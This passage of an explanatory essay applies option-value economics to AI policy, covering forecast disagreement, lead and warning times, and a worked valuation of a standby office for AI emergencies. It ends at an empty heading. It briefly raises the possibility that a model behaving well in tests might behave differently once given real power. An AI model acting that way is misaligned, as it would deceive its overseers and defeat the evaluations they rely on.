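# Option value and investing now in the capacity to act later on AI

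## Why the ability to act on AI has to be built before it is needed

Option value is the value of being able to make a choice later. The idea comes from economics and finance, and it matters for AI policy because decision-makers disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive. A government, an AI laboratory or a philanthropic funder can act on a large scale today, wait for better evidence, or pay a modest sum now for the ability to act fast if it has to. That ability is a real option. Someone acquires a real option by spending or holding back now, and it allows but does not oblige them to take a real-world action later.

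The action might be ordering a company to withdraw a model, or slowing the training of new models across the industry. The option could be a bill that has already been drafted, or equipment that lets inspectors check how a data centre uses its chips. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Options are useful mainly because nobody knows when such models will become dangerous, or whether they ever will, and forecasts differ more than a newcomer might expect.

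### How far the forecasts differ

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an April and May 2026 survey from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reports forecasts near the slow end of the range. LEAP is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier and a one-in-four chance of later than 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting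 records, gave 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is among those expecting the fastest progress. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

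Different definitions explain only some of this disagreement. The white-collar milestone sets a higher bar than LEAP's, since it requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually everything, yet the group expects it decades sooner. LEAP's price cap and the need for a majority of the panel to agree do push its date back somewhat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, similarly concludes that people across the field with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. It also cites a forecast from the middle of the range, an early 2026 median of about 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, which used a looser definition.

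The forecasts also move a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which polled 2,778 of them in October 2023. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Individual forecasters change their estimates too. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pushed his AGI estimate back from about 2027 to about 2030. He then brought his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By November he was among those expecting the superhuman researcher in 2027. This is probably honest updating, but a ministry that had tied its plans to any one of these dates would have rewritten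 them three times.

Even if AGI arrives late, AI could cause serious harm in the decades before it. In LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the following survey round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

### How fast capabilities moved in 2026

The clearest measure comes from computer security. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December 1 two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network, Zero Energy, in every completed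 run. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, and the models had no human help. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Early in the same year, Sarma and colleagues still listed frontier models as having limited ability to carry out complex operational tasks on their own in areas like computer security.

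Something similar happened during LEAP's survey, which asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for December. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a new measurement put it at 3.1 hours.

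AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR's assessment was nevertheless the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even that group's most aggressive model had put the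 chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4%.

LEAP's experts gave their 2050 median months before the METR assessment and the Zero Energy result, and some may have changed their forecasts since. The recent record suggests they should. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and only by a little. Eighteen months is a short record, and it is better evidence about next year than about 2040.

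### The pacing problem

Technology that changes in months outpaces institutions that need years to act, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reason, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

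Besides legislation, other parts of the capacity to act on AI also take a long time to build. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature, that developing a supply of skilled people takes sustained effort, and that computing infrastructure is slow to procure and build. Even the capacity to cushion job losses, through better unemployment insurance or retraining, requires years of legislative and administrative work. Money may shorten some of these delays, but it does not remove them.

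Starting early is hard because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem Amodei identifies as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might well have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risk. So Anthropic and others pressed for measures meant to "preserve optionality" and prepare for a fast reaction, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips.

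### Lead time and warning time

Whether it is safe to wait depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time is how long it takes to build a capacity from nothing, such as by passing a law, hiring inspectors or manufacturing devices. Warning time is the interval between a clear signal of danger and the moment when action stops helping. If lead time is longer than warning time, an actor who waits for a clear signal before starting to build the capacity will have it too late to help.

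A little algebra shows what preparation can and cannot change. Let *L* be the lead time, *W* the warning time, and *T* the time from today until the clear signal. Action stops helping at *T* + *W*. Someone who waits for the signal starts building at *T* and finishes at *T* + *L*, which is soon enough only if *L* ≤ *W*. Someone who starts today finishes at *L*, which is soon enough if *L* ≤ *T* + *W*. Starting now therefore makes the difference between success and failure when

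*W* < *L* ≤ *T* + *W*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing office takes three years to build and that the warning time is one year. If the signal comes four years from now, action stops helping in year five. An office begun today opens in year three, while one begun at the signal opens in year seven. If the signal comes next year, the deadline is year two and both are late. (The time it takes to use a finished capacity, such as a vote on a drafted bill, uses up warning time too.)

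Warning times for AI could be short. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with an epidemic. Closing borders early may contain a disease, even though the decision rests on poor information. By the time the information is good, the disease may have spread too far for closing borders to achieve much. They conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves, the reverse of what most officials would assume. It is uncertain how far the comparison applies, and they say only that a similar dynamic could apply to AI that spreads fast and gains abilities unpredictably.

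Warning time also depends on who is watching. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its visible effects on society. An evaluator who can test a model before release may notice the capability at the first of these stages, while a labour ministry watching wage statistics notices it at the last. Good testing therefore lengthens warning time, which is much of the practical case for bodies like AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests frontier models for the US government.

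Tests also take time to build, sometimes too long, and the cybersecurity test Zero Energy is a small example. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it and the models solved it on their first attempt. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The result was still a clear signal, but a test that a model passes every time cannot measure how much stronger the next model is, so the institute will need a harder one.

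### The vocabulary, through a deposit on a house

Suppose a couple has found a house they like in another city. They will want it only if one of them gets a job there, and they won't find out for two months. They could buy the house now and risk owning a home in the wrong place, wait and risk losing it to someone else, or pay the seller a non-refundable $3,000 to hold it for three months at an agreed price.

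The $3,000 is the **premium**, the price of acquiring an option and keeping it open. If the seller charges another $500 for each further month, that is also part of the premium, as a holding cost. Buying the house is the **exercise** of the option. The job offer is the **trigger**, the event that is supposed to lead to exercise. **Expiry** comes at the end of the three months, when the seller may sell to anyone. If the job falls through, the couple lose $3,000, but they were not foolish to pay it, because an option can't be judged by whether its holder ended up using it.

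Governments can likewise act now on AI, wait, or prepare to act later. Acting now could mean compulsory testing of frontier models, with a government power to block their release, which Amodei now favours because he thinks the risks have become plain enough. Waiting means putting off both the rules and the capacity to make them until the evidence is settled. Preparing means paying up front for drafted laws, trained people, agreements or equipment that someone can use at short notice. Some writers argue for doing this on a very large scale, under the name radical optionality. A government can combine these approaches, so it might require safety tests today and only prepare for measures as drastic as a halt to training.

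An option to act on AI differs from the couple's option on the house in two ways. The couple's contract states when their option expires, but an option to act on AI expires when action stops helping, which is *T* + *W* in the algebra above, and no document gives that date. There is also no equivalent of the seller, who has a duty to keep the house standing. A trained team disperses and a drafted bill goes out of date unless someone pays to maintain them.

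### What the RAND review recommends, and its warning

Sarma and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of the case for preparing under uncertainty, and they decline to endorse any forecast. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce mainly if it is far off. They would prioritise investments that are useful in either case: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination.

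They acknowledge that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems, and that premature rules can favour large incumbents and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure. They also note that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. These objections are stronger against early regulation than against modest spending on the capacity to act later. But that spending can grow, and it is easy to claim in a budget request that something is useful in every scenario.

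The review's warning is harder to answer. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Under the shortest credible timelines, Sarma and colleagues write, many of the preparations they recommend "would not mature in time to be useful". In the terms above, *L* is greater than *T* + *W*, so an option begun today expires before it is ready. They take this as a reason to act urgently and to start with the preparations that can be carried out quickly.

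People who expect AGI around 2050 lose little by following that ordering, because an agreement on access to models that takes a few months to negotiate does not stop anyone from also funding a ten-year research programme. For people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it is nearly the whole strategy, since most of the slower items on the list would not be ready until after that.

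## The option to wait and the option to act

The couple who wanted a house in another city could wait two months without paying anything. They paid $3,000 to be able to buy the house at the end of the wait. People use "option value" for both the option to wait and the option to act, and in debates about AI policy a good argument for waiting can easily be mistaken for an argument that waiting is safe.

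The option to wait is the freedom to leave a decision open until better information arrives. Economists first analyzed it for land development. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness area when the value of preserving it was still uncertain, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. An owner who waits can still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Waiting therefore has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought similar reasoning about business investment to a wide audience.

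Having the option to act later means first buying the capability to act. A government doesn't get a team of inspectors by postponing its decision about inspections. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) separates the option to wait from the option to act in a model of companies adopting AI. A firm can deploy a system across its business now, wait a period to see how good the technology becomes, or pay for a small pilot. Waiting and piloting both leave the big decision for later, but the pilot also gives the firm people who know how to use the system.

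In Tewari's notation a firm with capability *k* earns *AkM* from technology of quality *M*, where *A* measures how much the work matters, and it deploys later only if that exceeds the deployment cost *I*. With δ as the discount factor and E for the expected value,

waiting is worth δ E[max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)]

and a pilot that costs *p* and raises capability by *ℓ* is worth −*p* + δ E[max(*A*(*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)].

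The pilot beats waiting exactly when the extra capability is worth more than *p*. Greater uncertainty about *M* can raise the value of both, so uncertainty alone does not determine which is better. Tewari's model is purely theoretical and concerns private firms, but a government choosing between waiting and preparing faces the same comparison.

### Two measures of the option to wait

Economists measure the option to wait in two ways, and the answers can differ for the same decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets them side by side in a model with two periods. A decision-maker can take an irreversible step now, or hold off and perhaps take it in the second period. The truth about costs and benefits comes out in between. Four quantities matter:

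- *V*(now), the expected value of taking the step immediately
- *V*(never), the expected value of never taking it
- *V*(later, blind), the value of holding off and then choosing without having learned anything
- *V*(later, informed), the value of holding off, learning the truth and then choosing

**Quasi-option value**, the measure that grew out of Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work, is *V*(later, informed) − *V*(later, blind). It is the value of the information to someone who has already waited.

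**Real option value**, Dixit and Pindyck's measure, is the best the decision-maker can do when waiting is possible, minus the best they can do when the choice is now or never:

max{*V*(now), *V*(later, informed)} − max{*V*(now), *V*(never)}.

Neither real option value nor quasi-option value can be negative, but they support different conclusions. If real option value is positive, the decision-maker should wait. A positive quasi-option value is weaker evidence for waiting, because acting now may still be worth more. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing with equal chances. Suppose a gain in the second period is worth 60% of the same gain today. Starting now is worth 1 and waiting to learn is worth 0.9, of which 0.3 is quasi-option value, so the decision-maker should start now even though the information has value. Showing that a government would learn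 something by waiting therefore establishes only that quasi-option value is positive, not that the government should wait.

### Rinehart's case for not legislating yet

Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, applies the option to wait to AI bills. He thinks a widening gap between technology and law, known as the pacing problem, is often a reason to wait, though many people see it as a reason for legislators to hurry. Nobody knows in advance where a new technology will cause trouble, so a law written too early is likely to target the wrong problems. Regulators hold a "regulatory real option," meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The immediate benefits of a proposal to regulate today should therefore be weighed against the flexibility it uses up.

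He also denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, in addition to discrimination cases, consumer protection law and powers to recall products. He concedes that the regulator's flexibility feels like uncertainty to companies, which often want clear rules, but he thinks poorly conceived state laws could leave everyone worse off. He responds to critics who say the risks are too great to wait by arguing that the existing tools are robust and that the federal government should handle speculative risks. He holds that for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), "detection is more important than prevention".

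Rinehart could draw more support from formal economics than he does. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a government deciding when to impose a permanent cut in pollution whose social cost fluctuates unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act as soon as the harm is large enough for the expected benefit of the cut to cover its cost. In Pindyck's model, it should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that break-even level, where γ depends on the discount rate, the trend in the harm and its volatility. With a 4% discount rate, no trend and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. At 40% volatility, the multiple is about 3.7.

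More uncertainty always leads to more delay in Pindyck's models, even for pollution that never decays, though the effect is weaker in that case. Few things legislators deal with are as uncertain as AI. The strongest version of Rinehart's argument is therefore that legislators should commit to a law only when its benefits are well above its costs, and rely on existing law until then.

### Testing the argument on an example

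Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 40 and would prevent 100 of harm if a certain danger is real. There is a one-half chance that it is real, and by next year everyone will know whether it is. The government can impose the rule now or wait. Acting next year would prevent 90 of harm if the government has built some capacity to respond quickly by then, but only 20 if it hasn't. The values below are relative to doing nothing and leave out the cost of the capacity.

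| Course | If the danger is real | If it is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 − 40 = 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait with prepared capacity | 90 − 40 = 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait unprepared | 0 (acting would give 20 − 40, so the government does nothing) | 0 | 0 |

If the government already has the capacity in place, Rinehart is right, and waiting beats acting by 25 to 10. Without that capacity, waiting is the worst of the three options. The government learns the same thing in both cases, for free and with certainty, so better detection would not help an unprepared government.

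Traeger's definitions give the same result. With capacity, a government that had to choose next year without learning anything would impose the rule and get 5 (half of 90, minus 40). Quasi-option value is therefore 25 − 5 = 20, and real option value is 25 − 10 = 15. Without capacity both are zero, so in this example the option to wait has no value until someone has paid for the capacity to act.

If the government can act now, the capacity is worth up to 15, because a sensible government without it would act now and get 10. If the legislature won't pass the rule this year regardless of the analysis, the realistic alternative is to wait unprepared, and the capacity is worth up to 25. People who don't expect an AI law to pass soon therefore have more reason to pay for preparation than people who do.

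If late action prevents *h* of the harm, waiting is worth (*h* − 40)/2, which beats acting now when *h* is above 60. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on whether existing laws and institutions could still prevent more than 60% of the harm after a delay. For biased hiring software they quite possibly could, because the harm builds up gradually, courts already hear discrimination cases and victims can receive compensation. For a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, consumer protection law or a product recall seem unlikely to prevent most of the deaths. A count of 500 documents doesn't help much here, since it doesn't show which of them would let an official stop anything quickly.

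The example also favors waiting by assuming that everyone knows the truth by next year. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher's original result concerned information that arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. Some information about AI will arrive this way, since newspapers will report what the latest public models can do, but a lot of the important evidence is inside companies, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A government with no testers and no right to ask questions might know little more next year than it does now. In the example, waiting with capacity but learning nothing is worth only 5, less than acting now.

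### The two irreversibilities

The example also favours waiting by assuming that the 40 can't be recovered once the government imposes the rule. If the government could instead repeal the rule and recover *r* of the 40 when the danger turns out not to be real, acting now would be worth 10 + *r*/2, which equals the value of prepared waiting when *r* is 30. An easily reversible rule can be nearly as flexible as no rule. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a study of greenhouse gas policy, similarly suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave more flexibility.

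Usually part of the cost and part of the harm are irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting tension for pollution. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage turns out to be permanent, but also to buy less pollution-control equipment, in case it turns out to be a waste. Pindyck calls these two irreversibilities sunk costs and "sunk benefits", and reports that in Kolstad's work faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk costs. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either higher or lower emissions now.

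In AI policy, both acting and waiting can do irreversible harm. If a rule proves pointless, companies cannot recover the money they spent complying with it, and nobody can recover the time it took from useful research. Waiting can lead to deaths, which are permanent. It can also allow the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a release is permanent once enough people have copied them.

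Economists have looked for a general theorem that ranks the option to wait against the option to act. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare "learn then act" with "act then learn" in a model where people consume something that may later prove toxic. They ask whether the prospect of better science should make people consume less today. Expecting to know more makes the future look more manageable, which encourages consumption now. But it also makes future exposure depend more on what people learn, and cautious people respond to that extra uncertainty by consuming less now.

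In the cases with a clear answer, the second effect is larger only if people's absolute prudence, which measures how strongly they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For a utility function *v*, absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″ and absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′. For the standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the condition holds when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of this coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

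In their simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, going from no information to the most informative case cut present consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when past consumption was irreversible. With a coefficient of 2 and no irreversibility, the prospect of information made people consume more. Irreversible harm still favours caution in this model, but the effect may not be strong enough to determine the choice. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that early precaution has a weak economic basis for reasons like this, while *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

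Pindyck's contrary result, that uncertainty always favours delay, depends on harm building up gradually. In his models, adopting a policy commits society to the whole future stream of costs, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. This describes climate change fairly well but fits badly where a single month's delay could let a dangerous AI model out. He also admits that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme.

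Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, modelled possible catastrophes and found that the build-up of greenhouse gases affected the best policy more than sunk equipment did, a result they call "somewhat at odds with earlier findings". But nobody in their model can act on new information, so the option to wait has no value. Each of these results follows from modelling choices that seem reasonable, but a legislator can't use any of them to determine which irreversibility is larger for a particular AI rule. For that, the legislator needs estimates of how much of the rule's cost the government could recover and how much harm it could still prevent if it acted late. Preparation can raise the second figure, from 20 to 90 in the example, and its only sunk cost is the premium.

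### What counts as an option to act

An option gives its holder the power to act later and does nothing unless the holder uses it. Almost any spending on AI can be described as buying options, but insurance doesn't fit this definition. A fund that compensates the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack pays out after the damage and gives nobody the power to stop it.

Some measures are worth taking in every future, so they need no argument from option value. Better computer security at a power company, for example, is useful against human hackers even if AI never becomes dangerous. Many budgets combine such measures with spending on the option to act. If a technical team costs 5 a year and its everyday work is worth 4, only the remaining 1 is a premium for the ability to act in an emergency.

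Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object to managers who apply the term to any project they pay for in stages. They argue that the flexibility comes from being able to stop, so splitting one large payment into small ones doesn't by itself create an option. The holder of a financial option can't influence the share price, can look up the option's value on any day, and knows when it expires. Business projects often have none of these features. Adner and Levinthal therefore want a project's scope and the conditions for abandoning it fixed tightly at the start. Tewari condenses their warning into three requirements: a credible right, a bounded loss and a meaningful decision later.

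A draft emergency law with no sponsor and no fast route to a vote fails the first requirement, because nobody has a credible way to use it. A standby programme fails the second if its budget grows every year and it has no conditions for closure. A law that takes effect automatically in 2028 fails the third, because it is a delayed commitment.

The bounded loss is probably the hardest of the three to secure. Adner and Levinthal point out that nobody can prove a project would fail if it had more time and money. They also distinguish executives who "hold" an option from managers who "are" the option and whose careers depend on it. At one technology company, they heard of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving. Preparing for AI dangers can run into the same problem, because a year without incident never proves that the danger won't come,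 and the staff of a standby office will usually be the people most convinced that it will.

Strict deadlines and narrow mandates help, but Adner and Levinthal warn that they also waste discoveries nobody planned for. An office set up to watch for biological weapons might be the first to notice a threat to the banking system, but a narrow enough mandate would stop it from investigating further. A five-year budget, with a published list of the emergencies it covers and a vote to renew or widen it, would limit the loss and still leave room to pursue unexpected discoveries. The office would also need legal authority to act, or someone with that authority ready to use its work.

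## Working out what a preparedness investment is worth

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion over ten years on a standby office for AI emergencies, with the staff and legal powers to get a dangerous model withdrawn. The emergency may never come, or it may come when the minister won't act or after the office's best people have left. A decision tree helps separate these possibilities by setting out everything that can follow a choice and giving each branch a probability. The numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

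### Building the tree

Let *q* be the chance, here 10%, that during the ten years a situation arises in which fast action would help. Let *u* be the chance that someone with authority then decides to use the office. It is 50% here, because leaders often argue over whether the moment has come or hesitate to use powers they already have. Let *k* be the chance that the capacity still works if they do act, here 70% because standby capacity decays.

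The government gains only if the emergency comes, leaders act and the capacity works. The chance of all three is *quk*, or 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The gain is *B*, the loss avoided, which is 80, so the expected benefit is 2.8. *B* should exclude any loss that an improvised response would have avoided anyway, and it should be net of the cost of the action itself.

In the other 90% of cases no emergency comes, but leaders may use the office anyway after a false alarm. Let *f*, the chance of needless use, be 2%, and let *C*, the cost of that use, be 50, mostly from shutting down something useful. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.9. The government also pays a premium, *K*, in every case. This might be 0.5 to set up the office plus 0.15 a year for ten years, for a total of 2.

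| Branch | Probability | Gain or loss before the premium | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, leaders act, capacity works | 3.5% | +80 | +2.8 |
| Emergency, leaders act, capacity fails | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency, leaders do not act | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| No emergency, leaders act needlessly | 1.8% | −50 | −0.9 |
| No emergency, leaders do not act | 88.2% | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last column and subtracting the premium gives the value of the investment:

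*V* = *q*·*u*·*k*·*B* − (1 − *q*)·*f*·*C* − *K*

With these numbers *V* = 2.8 − 0.9 − 2 = −0.1, so the office is very slightly not worth having.

*V* compares paying for the office with doing nothing. This comparison suits a government that has already decided against heavy regulation for now, as *Radical Optionality* advises.

The office's supporters might calculate its value more simply, as a 10% chance of saving 80 for a price of 2, which comes to +6. They would be assuming that leaders always act when they should, that nothing decays and that false alarms never happen, so that *u* and *k* are 100% and *f* is zero.

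The two calculations also differ in how likely the emergency has to be. Setting *V* to zero and solving for *q* gives the break-even probability:

*q*\* = (*K* + *fC*) / (*ukB* + *fC*)

The office is worth funding if the chance of an emergency is above 2/80, or 2.5%, in the simple version of the calculation, and above 3/29, or 10.3%, in the full version. Someone who puts that chance at 5% would therefore fund the office using the simple version but refuse using the full one.

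### Where the value can be improved

A government can't do much about *q*, but it can change most of the other terms.

| Version | *V* when *q* is 10% | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | +6.0 | 2.5% |
| Full calculation | −0.1 | 10.3% |
| *u* raised to 80% | +1.6 | 6.6% |
| *k* raised to 95% | +0.9 | 7.7% |
| Both raised | +3.2 | 4.9% |
| *f* cut to zero | +0.8 | 7.1% |

Raising *u* from 50% to 80% adds about 1.7, so it would be worth spending almost the whole premium again to make leaders more ready to act. Raising *k* to 95% adds 1.0 if *u* is still 50%, but 1.6 if *u* is already 80%, because the two multiply and better equipment helps only if the government uses it. Both improvements together also lower the break-even point enough that someone who thinks an emergency is half as likely as the example assumes could still support the office.

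The formula treats the inputs as independent averages, which can matter more than any of the improvements. Suppose that half of emergencies are mild, with 20 to save and a 20% chance that leaders act, and half are severe, with 140 to save and an 80% chance. The average *u* is still 50% and the average *B* still 80, but leaders now act mostly when there is a lot to save. The expected benefit rises from 2.8 to 4.1, and *V* rises from −0.1 to about +1.2. If leaders instead froze in the worst emergencies because those were the most confusing, *V* would fall. Anyone relying on the formula should work out the expected benefit for a few kinds of emergency separately and then add the expected benefits together.

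It also leaves out the cost of a failed attempt. If that cost is 20, the second row of the first table contributes −0.3.

### Why uncertainty adds value

Disagreement about AI can be a reason to spend more on preparedness if the investor will be able to choose later how to act, though people often treat it as a reason to put off spending.

Suppose that acting costs a government 60. If the benefit is certain to be 80, the ability to act is worth 20. Now suppose that the benefit will be either 0 or 160, with equal chances, and that the government learns which before it decides. The average benefit is still 80, but the government acts only when the benefit is 160, gaining 100, and otherwise loses nothing. The ability to act is now worth half of 100, or 50.

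The additional 30 is quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from learning in time. If the government had to decide before finding out, the ability to act would be worth only 20. If the probability of finding out before the decision is *r*, the ability to act is worth 20 + 30*r*.

The answer also has to be accurate enough to change what the government does. Suppose a test points to the right one of the two possibilities with probability *a*. When it indicates that the benefit is large, acting is worth 160*a* − 60 on average. If the government acts only on that result, which it gets half the time, the ability to act is worth 80*a* − 30. That is 30 if the test is right 75% of the time, but 20 if it is right 62.5% of the time, which is no better than acting without a test.

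Disagreement among forecasters makes the option to act later more valuable only if the disagreement will be settled before the decision is due. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and by 2029 people will know whether they were right. That disagreement therefore adds value if the decision is due in 2030, but hardly any if it is due next spring. Some disagreements may not be settled before any deadline, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well with real power. A government facing one of those has to act on its best guess, and the disagreement doesn't make its options more valuable.

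The formula for *V* already includes this effect in the gap between *u* and *f*. Leaders in the example act in 50% of real emergencies but only 2% of quiet decades, so they must be able to tell the two apart fairly well. If they couldn't, *f* would also be 50%, and *V* would fall to −21.7. A government that knew its judgement was that poor would do better never to use the office and lose only the 2 it had paid.

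### Why financial option pricing does not carry over

Finance has a famous formula for pricing options, and it is tempting to use it here. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973. For an option to buy a share at price *X* after *T* years, the value is

*S*·N(*d*₁) − *X*·e^(−*rT*)·N(*d*₂)

where *d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*X*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*. *S* is today's share price, *r* is the interest rate (not the probability *r* above), σ is the share's volatility and N is the cumulative normal distribution. No forecast of whether the share will rise appears anywhere in it.

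People who disagree about whether a share will rise must still agree on the price of an option to buy it, as a small example shows. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 next month. An option to buy it then at $100 will pay either $20 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can borrow $60, add $6.67 of their own and buy two-thirds of a share. Next month that holding will be worth $80 or $60, so after repaying the loan the trader will have $20 or nothing, exactly what the option pays. The option must therefore also cost $6.67, because otherwise someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a risk-free profit.

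This reasoning requires a traded asset whose price follows the harm that a government could prevent by withdrawing an AI model, and nobody trades one. Shares in AI companies are a poor substitute, because they might rise as models become more powerful and fall because of a price war unrelated to danger. Without such an asset, investors can't hedge the risk by holding something that cancels it out, so the value of the option again depends on the forecasts that people disagree about.

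There is also no agreed volatility for AI harm. Share traders estimate volatility (σ) from years of daily prices, but here someone would have to make it up, and the result depends heavily on it. With a share price of 80, an exercise price of 60, five years to run and no interest, the formula values the option at about 25 if volatility is 20% a year and about 62 if it is 100%. The five years are a guess too, since nobody knows when an option to act on AI expires.

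Even with all these inputs, the formula would probably give too high a value, because it assumes that the holder exercises the option whenever doing so is profitable and that the other side honours the contract. In the decision tree, this is equivalent to setting *u* and *k* to 100% and *f* to zero, as in the simple calculation that gave +6. Rinehart uses the idea of an option from finance without the pricing method, which seems the right approach.

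### Break-even analysis

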